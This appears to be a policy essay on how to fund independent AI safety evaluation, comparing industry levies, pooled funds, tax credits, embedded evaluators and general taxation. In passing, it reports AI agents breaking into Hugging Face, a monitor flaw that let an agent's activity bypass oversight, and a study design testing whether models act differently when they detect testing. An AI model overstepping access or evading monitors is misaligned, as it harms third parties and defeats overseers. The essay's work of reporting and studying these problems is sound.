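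Sponsors still have some influence. The Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bars sponsors' employees from both committees and from decisions on applications, but lets sponsors comment on a draft call. It also allows the institute to use sponsors' employees on site visits when they have the most suitable expertise. In AI, that exception could apply so often that the rule would have little effect, because developers' staff often know the newest models best.

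The second committee costs little compared with the studies it reviews. In the year to June 2025, the Health Effects Institute spent $4.8 million on the studies in its main research programmes and about $400,000 on reviewing them, according to its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). For each dollar that went to the studies, the institute spent 32 cents on planning, selection, management and review, including 8 cents on review.

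The same accounts show a weakness in joint funding. EPA grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA also paid for separate energy research, and its total support rose, but the air pollution programme now appears to depend more on industry.

The institute has confirmed findings that were inconvenient for companies that sell or burn fossil fuels. Two large studies in the 1990s linked fine particles in the air to early death, and groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries tried to discredit the studies. Inside Climate News reports that the institute reanalysed the data and affirmed the findings. This is only one case, but similar disputes would test an AI fund, since the result was unwelcome to an industry and both sides needed an independent reviewer.

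The institute's pace would suit AI less well. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, an early review by Congress's auditors, found that the institute had started 49 projects and completed 4. Findings about how smoke affects lungs stay useful for decades, but a developer may withdraw an AI model before a committee has finished discussing it. An AI fund could keep the second committee but let researchers publish first, with their work clearly labelled as awaiting review.

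### What a grant should require

A grant agreement can control what a researcher does, discloses and publishes, but it cannot bind a developer that has not signed it. The rules on access and retaliation therefore have to be legal duties on the companies that pay the levy.

Disclosure of interests guards against hidden payments that bias a study. The Health Effects Institute asks researchers to report income above $3,000 over the past 36 months, along with patents, investments and support in kind, such as equipment or travel. An AI fund should also ask about free computing power, early access to models and job offers. Larger conflicts require more than disclosure. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their immediate family own shares, and Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between industry and auditing in either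 direction. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues against excluding everyone with past ties to a developer, because so few people have the necessary expertise.

An evaluator's payment must not depend on the result. A bonus for a clean report would reward leniency. Kalkar and colleagues also rule out paying more for each failure found, which would tempt the evaluator to report one fault as several.

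A plan fixed in advance prevents researchers from running many tests and reporting only those that gave the results they hoped for. Suppose a model has no fault, but each test has a 5 percent chance of indicating one by accident. In 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Brundage and colleagues reasonably want auditors to be able to change direction when they find something unexpected. Kalkar and colleagues allow this if evaluators record and justify each change and distinguish planned tests from later exploration.

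Freedom to publish guards against suppression. The Health Effects Institute's *Investigator Commitments* requires researchers to share all their results, including those that journals do not accept. Outside investigators at AI companies have had much weaker rights. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate at its offices. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. They also discuss persuading companies to take part by offering exit clauses, which let a developer block the findings altogether. A fund would not need to offer these clauses if companies had a legal duty to cooperate with it.

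Some delay in publication is necessary for security. When METR tested how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, it found that changing a single setting would route an agent's activity around the monitor. Publishing that detail before Anthropic fixed it could have helped someone exploit the flaw. But an unlimited delay would amount to suppression, so the condition needs a deadline and a narrow definition of what a company may remove. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers redact commercially sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This distinction is sound but hard to apply, because almost any serious fault is commercially sensitive.

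Open methods let others check the work and prevent a group from using the fund's money to build a test and then selling it. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Policy on the Provision of Access to Data Underlying HEI-Funded Studies* (2025) asks researchers to provide their data as soon as possible after publication. If a third party owns confidential data, the researcher refers requests to the owner. In AI the owner would often be the developer under study, so anyone who doubted a finding about a company would have to ask that company for the data. The fund could instead keep a secure copy for any team it pays to repeat the work. It should also let researchers withhold tools that would mainly help attackers.

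A right of access to models keeps a developer from blocking an unwelcome study. Charnock and colleagues recommend that researchers get the same access as company staff who do similar work, and that the company explain any refusal. The right also needs limits. Kalkar and colleagues point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires researchers to show that a request is necessary and proportionate and lets companies offer alternative data. They would also accept "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a developer could not withhold information in order to pass.

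Researchers also need protection from retaliation, or they may soften a finding for fear of a lawsuit or a closed account. Charnock and colleagues suggest a *safe harbour*, a promise by the developer not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice. The law should extend the promise to cover account closures and preserve whistleblowers' rights. These protections would do little about quieter pressure, such as a university discouraging a researcher because it hopes for a donation.

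### A model condition on publication

The publication condition could be short:

Under the grant conditions, the researcher must publish the full results, whatever they are, within 90 days of completing the work. At least 30 days before publication, the researcher must send a draft to every developer whose systems it discusses. A developer may identify factual errors and ask the researcher to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but the researcher decides whether to make these changes. The report must state where it omits material at a developer's request, whether the omission affects a conclusion, and any disagreement that remains. The fund's security reviewer may delay publication of details about an unrepaired weakness once, for up to 90 days. The reviewer may also permanently withhold instructions for causing serious harm, but not the finding itself. Nobody else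 may prevent or delay publication.

The second and third clauses follow Charnock and colleagues, who recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and say whether redactions affect their conclusions. The fourth gives the security decision to someone who works for neither the developer nor the researcher. Ninety days may be too short for some repairs, but a developer that could extend the deadline would have less reason to hurry.

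The condition requires more openness than Kalkar and colleagues propose for evaluations. They would give the full report to the company and the licensing body, and to a regulator or court when necessary, while the public would receive a structured statement of the scope, overall result and limitations. That statement may be enough for a school deciding whether to buy a tutoring program, but other scientists need to read the evidence behind research to build on it.

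### One grant from call to publication

Suppose the committee wants to know whether AI models behave better when they detect that they are being tested, which is the question behind the $2 million grant in the opening example. In January it publishes a draft call for applications. A developer asks it to exclude models that are not yet on sale. The committee publishes the comment and rejects it, because problems are cheaper to fix before a model is released.

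Fourteen groups apply. Outside experts score the applications, and a committee member who worked with one applicant two years ago leaves the room while the others discuss that application. The winning group plans to give a model 400 tasks, each in one version with obvious signs of a test and another that looks like ordinary office work. Before starting, the group states that it will treat a difference of at least 5 percentage points in unsafe actions as evidence that the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

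The administrator pays the group $600,000 at the start, so that it can hire staff, and another $600,000 when the group finishes collecting data. The administrator pays $400,000 when the group hands over its evidence and the last $400,000 when the group submits the final report. None of these payments depends on what the group finds.

The model takes unsafe actions in 16 of the obvious tests (4 percent) and 52 of the ordinary-looking tasks (13 percent). The group sends the draft to the developer, which raises three objections:

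- The group accidentally used an old version of the model for 60 of the 400 tasks.
- The ordinary-looking tasks were harder, which could explain the extra unsafe actions.
- The report should omit the example tasks because they could damage sales.

The first objection is factual and correct, so the group removes those 60 tasks from both sets. This leaves 14 unsafe actions in 340 obvious tests and 40 in 340 ordinary-looking tasks. The difference falls from 9 percentage points to 7.6, which is still above the threshold.

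The second objection concerns interpretation. The group keeps its conclusion but prints the objection and the group's reply. It refuses the third request because the examples contain no trade secrets and would not help an attacker.

The report appears with a notice that independent review is under way. Two months later, a separate panel publishes its review. The panel considers the work careful but agrees that the difference in task difficulty could explain part of the result. The protected reserve then funds another group to repeat the study with equally difficult tasks, and the developer cannot veto that work. If the reported difference disappears, the second group publishes that result under the same condition.

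### Could someone capture the committee?

A committee is *captured* when it begins to serve a group from which it should be independent. Industry is the most obvious threat, because developers have the money, the experts and the jobs that researchers may want later. Recusal, waiting periods and the ban on developers voting deal with direct conflicts of interest. Publishing developers' comments on draft calls makes it harder for them to steer the questions in private. The fund should not copy the Health Effects Institute's rule that its Board must be acceptable to industry sponsors, since a developer could use it to keep out a critic. Even with these rules, committee members may still hope for a future job with a developer, and longer waiting periods would make it harder to recruit members from a small field.

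A government could capture the committee by appointing allies or dismissing members whose grants embarrass it. Kalkar and colleagues want an "independently selected" committee but do not specify who would select it. The law could divide the appointments among several bodies, such as scientific academies and a legislative committee, and stagger the terms so that no government could replace everyone at once. Dismissal should require a stated reason and the consent of someone outside the government. The trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms, is a partial precedent, because separate trustees have to consent before anyone ends a board member's contract. The public body that approves the AI fund's fees and budget should have no power over individual grants.

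Capture by one school of safety research is harder to prevent, because its members may have no financial interest to disclose. Some researchers think loss of human control over AI is the main danger, while others give priority to harms that people already suffer, such as unfair decisions about jobs or benefits. Kalkar and colleagues criticise current legislation for concentrating on catastrophic risks, and they cite a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about risk. A committee drawn from those circles could reject good proposals because all its members thought them unimportant. A committee chosen to correct the imbalance could neglect catastrophic risks in the same way.

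Fixed terms and outside reviewers from several fields would help prevent one school of thought from dominating the grants. The committee could also publish its reasons for rejecting applications, so that outsiders could spot a pattern in its decisions. A stronger rule would give each member a small budget to award without majority approval. If seven of nine members belonged to one school, ordinary voting could leave the other two unable to fund any work they favored. If each member controlled 3 percent of the grant money, those two could still direct 6 percent to work that the majority would reject. Members would have to follow the usual conflict-of-interest rules, and outside experts would still have to find the work technically sound.

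That would preserve a minority approach, but it would not settle how much money each danger should get. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and call for more research on them. Until there is a better method, the legislature should decide broadly how to divide the money between catastrophic and everyday harms, because that choice depends on values as well as expertise and voters can hold legislators responsible for it.

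## The case for company budgets and voluntary funds

People who prefer company budgets and voluntary funds first point out that a fund like the one in the last section would need a statute, an administrator and a committee before it could pay for any research, and that its researchers would still be studying models that belong to the developers. A developer's own staff can examine a model while it is still in training, on computers the company already has. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, including research on controlling its models, checks on training data and monitoring for criminal use. An outside fund could pay people to study these tasks, but the developer would still have to carry them out.

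Companies can also act faster than legislatures. Anthropic's chief executive promised in September 2026 to bring independent evaluators into the company, and a team from METR began to receive access about a month later, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The audits in Illinois's new law, by contrast, do not start until 2028. Delay matters because the product changes so quickly. Ball notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly, and that some legal thresholds failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, which were clearly at the frontier.

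A levy might also change how managers think about safety. When a developer sets its own safety budget, the safety team can argue for more money whenever it finds something alarming. A levy is a bill that the company's accountants will try to reduce, and once it is paid, managers may feel that they have done their part. This effect is plausible for a large levy, but less plausible for a charge of 0.1 percent of revenue.

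Some defenders of the voluntary approach also want outside oversight of companies. Ball proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that take more care than the law normally requires. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The private bodies would compete, partly on cost, so Ball includes safeguards to stop them lowering their standards to attract developers. The scheme would support oversight more than research, and some victims of misuse would lose the chance to sue the developer.

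### Promising a share of the budget

In 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind when it pledged 20 percent of its computing budget to a "superalignment" team that would study severe risks from advanced AI. The team ended within a year and both its leaders resigned, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

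Leike's complaint suggests that the team could not always get the computing power it needed, but it does not establish how much of the promised 20 percent the team received. To check a pledge like this, an outsider would have to know the company's total computing power, the team's share of it and which year's total the company meant. The year matters because a fifth of one year's total may be a small fraction of the next year's if computing power is growing fast.

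Americans for Responsible Innovation also recounts reports that OpenAI rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to keep its lead over competitors. A later internal analysis found that the model exceeded the company's own limit for harmful persuasion. If a company can reassign staff and computers to safety work within a week, it can withdraw them as quickly when a launch is due.

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers asked companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers*). A developer with a hypothetical research budget of $6 billion a year would have to spend at least $2 billion of it this way. OpenAI would owe about $70 million under a 0.1 percent levy on the higher revenue figure,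 so a company that accepted the target could easily spend more than any likely levy would take from it.

But a target is only a request, and a company could get closer to it by counting privacy or fairness work it already does. The researchers did not want to rely on goodwill alone, so they also asked governments to make developers legally liable for harms the developers could have foreseen and prevented.

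### Paying into a common fund

When companies fund safety research from their own budgets, each one chooses who examines it, a weakness that a pooled fund addresses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an AI Safety Fund that combines company money with donations. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the Meridian Institute at first ran this fund independently of the companies. Rival developers can therefore pay into a shared fund and let someone else run it, though no law required them to keep this arrangement.

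Koivula and Tlaie propose building on this with an AI Assessment Fund, to which each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this amount with what a large listed American company pays its auditors. The Forum would bring the first members together and supply the initial money, and philanthropists could add more.

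The fund, not the company under assessment, would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, which would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. Assessors would need a record of relevant work and good security. An assessor that worked with only one developer would have to rotate after a set period to keep the two from becoming too close.

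This is close to the design of Kalkar and colleagues, except that theirs is set by statute. Contributions would also grow with the companies' spending without renegotiation, but as with any charge on capital spending, a developer that rents its computers would pay little.

Koivula and Tlaie take their inspiration from German boiler inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed a person, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, part of a system that now certifies cars and medical devices. This shows that firms can create a respected inspector themselves, but those firms had better incentives than AI developers do. A brewer whose boiler exploded lost his own brewery, and an association that insured its members had to pay when its inspectors missed a fault. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital,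 the hospital suffers most of the damage, and the other developers in the pool are unharmed.

Koivula and Tlaie partly recognise this, since they hope insurers will eventually offer lower premiums to companies that undergo assessment, which they say would need strong liability laws. Their voluntary fund would then depend on legislation, though the law would cover who pays for damage and would not require anyone to fund research.

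The more immediate problem is getting companies to join, since each would benefit from the fund even if only its rivals paid for it. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so everyone would notice who had refused, and the sums are small enough that a company might pay to avoid embarrassment. Once the fund is running, having so few members becomes a disadvantage, because a single departure could cut its income by a fifth. Koivula and Tlaie also want to penalise companies that retaliate against assessors, but a voluntary fund that punishes a member may lose that member's contributions.

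### Paying companies through the tax system

A tax credit lets the company choose its research and uses public money to make that research cheaper. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a 25 percent credit. To claim it, a developer would have to raise its spending, publish its findings, and maintain a public policy on how it will manage the risks of more capable models. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit, so the government would not need a new body. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

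The credit may be worth less than 25 percent of a company's safety spending. A credit normally reduces the tax bill, but in Haykel's example, a developer that spends $40 million on safety instead pays no tax on $10 million of its income. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, that saves the company $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of its safety spending. This also makes the weak maintenance of effort rule less expensive, since the public would pay $2.1 million instead of $10 million for $1 million of extra research.

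Neither version would help a developer that makes no profit and owes no income tax. Haykel suggests that such companies could receive the credit in cash or pass it to another taxpayer. That would make the credit useful to OpenAI and Anthropic, but taxpayers would be giving grants to some of the most valuable private companies in the world. The publication rule would help the tax authorities judge whether a project was really safety research, since outsiders could object if a company claimed the credit for ordinary product development.

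*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, by Eyal and Arbel, proposes credits for companies that do safety research and for customers who buy safe AI products. Companies that broke the rules would face rising tax penalties, and the government would spend the proceeds on public safety research. The customer credit is attractive because it would let a safer developer win sales from a careless one. The penalties are a less dependable way to fund research, because if they worked, companies would comply and the income would stop, perhaps halfway through a five-year study.

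### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" as well. Earlier evaluators had mostly tested finished or nearly finished models from outside, so they learned little about how a company trained or monitored its models.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, about three times the $65 million that a 0.1 percent levy on its reported revenue of $65 billion would raise. This is probably the best evidence for the voluntary approach. But the investment is an expectation, not a binding commitment, and Anthropic decides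 how to spend the money.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out this arrangement. It asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

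Some non-profit evaluators avoid the problem by refusing developers' money. METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, although companies give it free access to their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, almost as much as AISI's annual budget. Donors can therefore finance a substantial independent evaluator. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement in which Transluce takes no fee and OpenAI pays the computing costs.

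These groups refuse payment, but they do not have equal freedom. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic plans three levels of access, with METR at the highest and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, at the lowest.

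OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. The arrangements with the clearest published terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, at roughly the level of the company's risk assessors | Its findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions that it can challenge in public |
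| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | Two reports, but nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests of their behaviour, for six weeks | Findings on released models only, subject to redaction of non-public information |

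Apollo's terms prevent OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These protections are useful, but the ban on publishing results about internal models leaves the public uninformed about systems that a company may use for months before releasing, or never release.

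Several researchers complained that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI approves individual members of some research teams and sets different terms for each group. Transluce, which accepted the terms, agrees that its access is not "employee-like".

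OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, although the two sides have not settled the details.

Access to staff helps evaluators only if the staff are willing to talk. While OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them attributed their dismissals to how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account. One of the two also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Evaluators cannot easily correct for what frightened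 employees leave out.

### The White House accord

The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 gives these arrangements some political backing but no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). CNBC quotes it as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The signatories still have to work out who should pay the evaluators, how much access they should have and who they should report to.

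A company could satisfy that wording by choosing and paying its own assessor, which is the auditee-pays model that pooled funds try to replace. The accord is also weaker than what the companies had already promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI's announcement presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access. He accepts that OpenAI may have satisfied the accord but thinks the company appears to be retreating from Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomes the assessments because nobody forced OpenAI to allow them.

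### When a company changes its mind

The main objection to all these arrangements is that a voluntary funder can reduce, redirect or end its support, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce will expire after months or weeks unless it renews them. A company can also steer its support towards work that it finds useful. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. That research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to help the public judge the company.

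Defenders can reply that public promises are hard to break. Critics could compare OpenAI's terms with what Altman had said, and the company had to answer them within days. Pressure seems to have worked better at Anthropic. Reuters reported in October 2026 that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. Anthropic ended up without a veto over METR's findings. A company can also commit itself by paying several years' contributions into a trust in advance or by signing a long contract with a pooled fund. Compulsory payment does not guarantee permanent support either, because a legislature can cut a statutory fund.

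This reply is more convincing about money than about access. A trust could hold five years of contributions, and METR's donors could keep it going if every developer stopped cooperating. But neither the trust nor the donors could secure access in advance to a model that a company has not yet built. METR can afford to study OpenAI's next model, but it needs OpenAI's permission to look inside the company while the model is in training.

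## The case for general taxation without ring-fencing

Governments pay for much scientific research out of general taxation, and some policy writers want them to pay for AI safety research in the same way. Legislators would decide the amount, and no developer could reduce it by withdrawing support. The argument is that much of this research is a public good that hospitals, banks and schools can all use, so it is reasonable to ask taxpayers as a whole to pay. The match between those who pay and those who benefit is imperfect because people in other countries benefit too. British taxpayers, for example, pay for tests of American models, and the results are useful wherever people use those models.

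### Evaluation as public infrastructure

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes this case for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. In its model, a company that builds a test chooses its investment I to maximise αV(B) − C(I), where B is the quality of the test, V its value to society, C the cost, and α the fraction of the value that the builder can collect. The best investment for society would maximise V(B) − C(I). Because α is less than 1, the builder stops investing while another dollar would still bring society more than a dollar of benefit. Suppose a new set of questions costs $2 million and is worth a total of $10 million to everyone who would use the results. A builder that can collect only 15 percent of that value, or $1.5 million, will not write the questions.

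Tests also become less useful over time. A question that every leading model can answer no longer distinguishes between them, and questions that leak into training data measure memory more than ability. SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, lasted about 18 months before models outperformed people on it. Replacements have to be harder, and few experts can write them, so the cost rises as models improve. Esposito and Zhang therefore want lasting public investment in institutes like NIST, with legal protection from the companies whose models they test. The institutes would keep current questions secret but publish how they choose and check them.

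The evidence that these experts are scarce comes from pay data at micro1, a company that supplies them. The premium workers earned over their usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. But micro1 would gain if governments bought more of this work, and nobody has measured α. The argument is also stronger for making someone other than the builder pay than for making the taxpayer pay. Esposito and Zhang would accept "quasi-public" investment, which could include a levy.

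### Why finance ministries resist ring-fencing

Most British taxes go into a single account, the Consolidated Fund, which pays for public services and ends each day with a balance of zero, according to HM Treasury's *Consolidated Fund Account 2025-26*. This keeps decisions about raising money separate from decisions about spending it. The Treasury minister Patricia Hewitt told MPs that the government generally sets spending by need, not by the source of the revenue (Hansard, 1998).

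HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* for 2025–26 turns that principle into rules. It defines a tax as any compulsory payment for which the payer gets nothing directly in return, including a charge on businesses to remedy a harm they cause, such as pollution. A levy on frontier developers for safety research would almost certainly count as a tax. A department cannot normally keep such money unless the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, agrees to an exception.

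The guidance lists nine criteria for an exception. An AI safety levy should meet the first, because the payers cause the need for the spending. It would less easily meet the fifth, which requires a clear advantage over increasing the department's budget. The Treasury gives the example of a service whose workload changes unpredictably for outside reasons. Evaluation might qualify, since nobody in government knows how many models developers will release next year, but a programme of research grants probably would not.

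Other criteria conflict with the idea of an independent fund. A minister would normally set the level of the charge, the Treasury would periodically review whether the levy should exist at all, and the fund would have to return any surplus, including the £3 million left over in the earlier example of a ring-fenced fund. But Parliament could write different rules into the Act that created the levy. HM Treasury's *Service level costing* tells public bodies to check the statute behind a charge to see whether they may keep the income.

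The economic objection to ring-fencing is that the right amount to raise from a tax is rarely the right amount to spend on a particular programme. In *Hyping hypothecation*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research group, cites the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use. The government introduced it in 2001 along with a cut in employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax, so that businesses would pay no more overall. By 2011–12 the levy was due to raise £0.7 billion, while the cut cost about £1.3 billion.

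Revenue from an AI levy could outgrow or fall short of research needs much faster. OpenAI's bill would be more than three times as large on the higher 2026 run rate as on its 2025 revenue, and the number of good research projects is unlikely to have grown as fast. If the AI market collapsed, the fund would shrink even though existing models would be as dangerous as before. BBC News' *Why the Treasury is no fan of a ring-fenced 'NHS tax'* quotes a similar objection that, under strict ring-fencing for health, a recession would have forced the government either to cut health spending or to raise National Insurance rates. The Treasury's rule on surpluses would prevent a research fund from saving in good years to spend in bad ones.

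Ring-fencing also locks in spending priorities. As The King's Fund's *Hypothecated funding for health and care* (2018) explains, the more tax a government earmarks, the less flexibility it has. Britain's autumn 2026 Budget put at least £415 million into AI security. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI, £70 million for a centre dealing with software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national cyber shield. A fund restricted to AI safety research could not have paid for most of this. A broader legal purpose would allow this spending, but would also let ministers spend the fund on almost anything connected with AI.

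Lastly, a fund financed by a share of AI revenue has a financial interest in AI sales. Suppose its researchers find a fault that would justify delaying a new model for six months, and the developer expects to earn $10 billion from the model in that time. If the fund received 0.1 percent of revenue, the delay would cost it $10 million. The administrator responsible for paying the researchers next year would think about that loss, even though the researchers themselves might not.

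General taxation reduces this conflict but does not remove it, because governments also want AI companies to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the security package partly as a way to give investors the confidence to build in Britain. According to techUK, the biosecurity programme will also receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. A tax-funded body can therefore still depend on the companies for some of its resources.

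### The case for ring-fencing

Supporters of ring-fencing reply that voters do not trust governments to spend a general tax increase well. *Hypothecated Health Taxes* (Jones, 1995) suggests that people who distrust every government may still accept higher taxes for health, and that earmarking offers them some safeguard. Suppose a household is willing to pay £2 a year for AI safety research but opposes a £200 rise in income tax that would fund the research along with other spending. If the government offers only the £200 package, the household will vote against research it wants, whereas a separate tax would let it support the research alone.

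There is some evidence of this effect for health. The Week's *What are the pros and cons of a ring-fenced NHS tax?* cites a King's Fund survey in which two-thirds of the public were willing to pay more tax for the National Health Service. But almost every voter expects to use a hospital, while few will ever read AI safety research. A levy on developers would also be visible mainly to the companies, because it would not appear on voters' tax bills.

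Ring-fenced money is harder to cut, and for AI this is the more important argument for ring-fencing. A minister who takes £20 million from a research budget to cover an overspend elsewhere may attract no attention. Taking it from a statutory fund would mean breaking or changing a law, usually in public. Safety research needs this protection more than hospitals do, because patients would notice a cut to hospitals and safety research has no similar group of users.

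The Institute for Fiscal Studies doubts that the public could check a government's promise that a new tax will increase spending on a particular purpose. If the purpose is research, for example, nobody can know what the government would have spent on it without the tax. The institute thinks a government should justify the tax and the spending separately. That is good advice for a tax that tops up an existing programme, but it is less convincing for a fund that publishes its own accounts and receives no other public money.

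British governments also ring-fence more than the Treasury's reputation suggests. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, finds earmarked taxes "everywhere", although some are only symbolic. National Insurance is the best-known example. Tax Journal's *Hypothecation health taxation and hysterisis* (2018) calls its earmarking "weak and nominal", because the government borrows the fund's surpluses and covers its deficits from general taxes. That arrangement avoids sudden cuts to pensions in a recession, but only because the ring-fence is weak. A research fund that needed the same support in a bad year would have to ask the Treasury for money, and would lose some of the independence ring-fencing was meant to give it.

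### Tax-funded institutes in Britain and the United States

AISI is the strongest practical argument for general taxation, because it tests models and gives grants without a levy, and its budget can grow quickly. In October 2026, after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, the British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is roughly twice the institute's annual budget. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked for an increase, so at least part of the industry is happy for taxpayers to fund the institute.

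However, the increase came after the incidents, and research that could have prevented them would have needed the money earlier. A government that responds to alarming news may also lose interest when the news improves.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, recommended making AISI an independent statutory body. It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which became less effective because it never received the independence the government had planned for it. The paper also advised against giving AISI regulatory powers, because companies might then trust it less. However secure its budget, an institute without such powers needs developers to cooperate, much as METR does. The paper supported a public institute but argued that there was a strong case for exploring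 industry contributions to testing, as in other regulated sectors.

American policy has been less stable. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI provided for safety evaluations, but it is no longer in force, as Esposito and Zhang note. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI, dropping "safety" from its title. Congress also sets the institute's budget one year at a time. A researcher planning a five-year study could not rely on the institute keeping the same purpose throughout.

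A levy alone would not have prevented these changes, since a president can redirect an office however it is funded. A statute gives more protection because repealing it requires a vote in both houses of Congress, whereas a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order alone. A tax-funded institute could also have that protection, so the American experience supports putting safety institutes into law more than it supports any particular way of funding them.

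### Other claims on AI tax revenue

Other groups besides safety researchers want a share of AI companies' money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill by Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee that would fund jobs if AI causes unemployment. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would give the public half of each large AI company. The French developer Mistral has proposed a European levy to support culture.

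| Proposal | Charge | Who would pay | What it would fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar bill | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more, with higher rates as unemployment rises above 5% | Major AI companies | Jobs in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
| Sanders bill | New shares, until the Treasury holds 50% of the company | Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts | Direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment |
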